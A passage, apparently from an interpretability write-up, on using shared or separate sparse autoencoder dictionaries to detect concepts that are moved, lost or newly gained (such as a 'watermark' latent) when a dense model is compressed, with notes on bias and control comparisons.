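Each latent then has one direction per model. In the example, a moved "beak" latent would have the direction (0, 1, 0) in the dense model's decoder and (0, 0, 1) in the compressed model's. A new "watermark" latent would have a direction of practically zero length for the dense model and (0, 0, 1) for the compressed one. The moved and new concepts, which looked the same in the old dictionary, can therefore be told apart. A lost concept would have a clearly nonzero direction for the dense model and one of practically zero length for the compressed model.

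A shared code has its own bias, though, towards concepts that both models represent. A latent for such a concept reduces the error in both models, while a latent for an equally common and equally strong concept that only the compressed model represents reduces the error in that model alone. When latents are scarce, training will therefore favour shared concepts, and the two models will look more alike than they are. The encoder must also have access to the compressed model's activations, because a code computed from the dense model alone can contain a watermark only if the dense model's activations reflect the watermark or something that occurs with it.

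Two separate dictionaries avoid this bias, but dictionaries trained on the same model with different seeds differ considerably, so many apparent gains and losses would come from the SAEs. Whichever method researchers choose, they should also apply it to pairs without compression: the dense model and its finetuned copy, and two SAEs trained on the same model. If "beak" also disappears in one of these pairs, pruning is a poor explanation for its loss.
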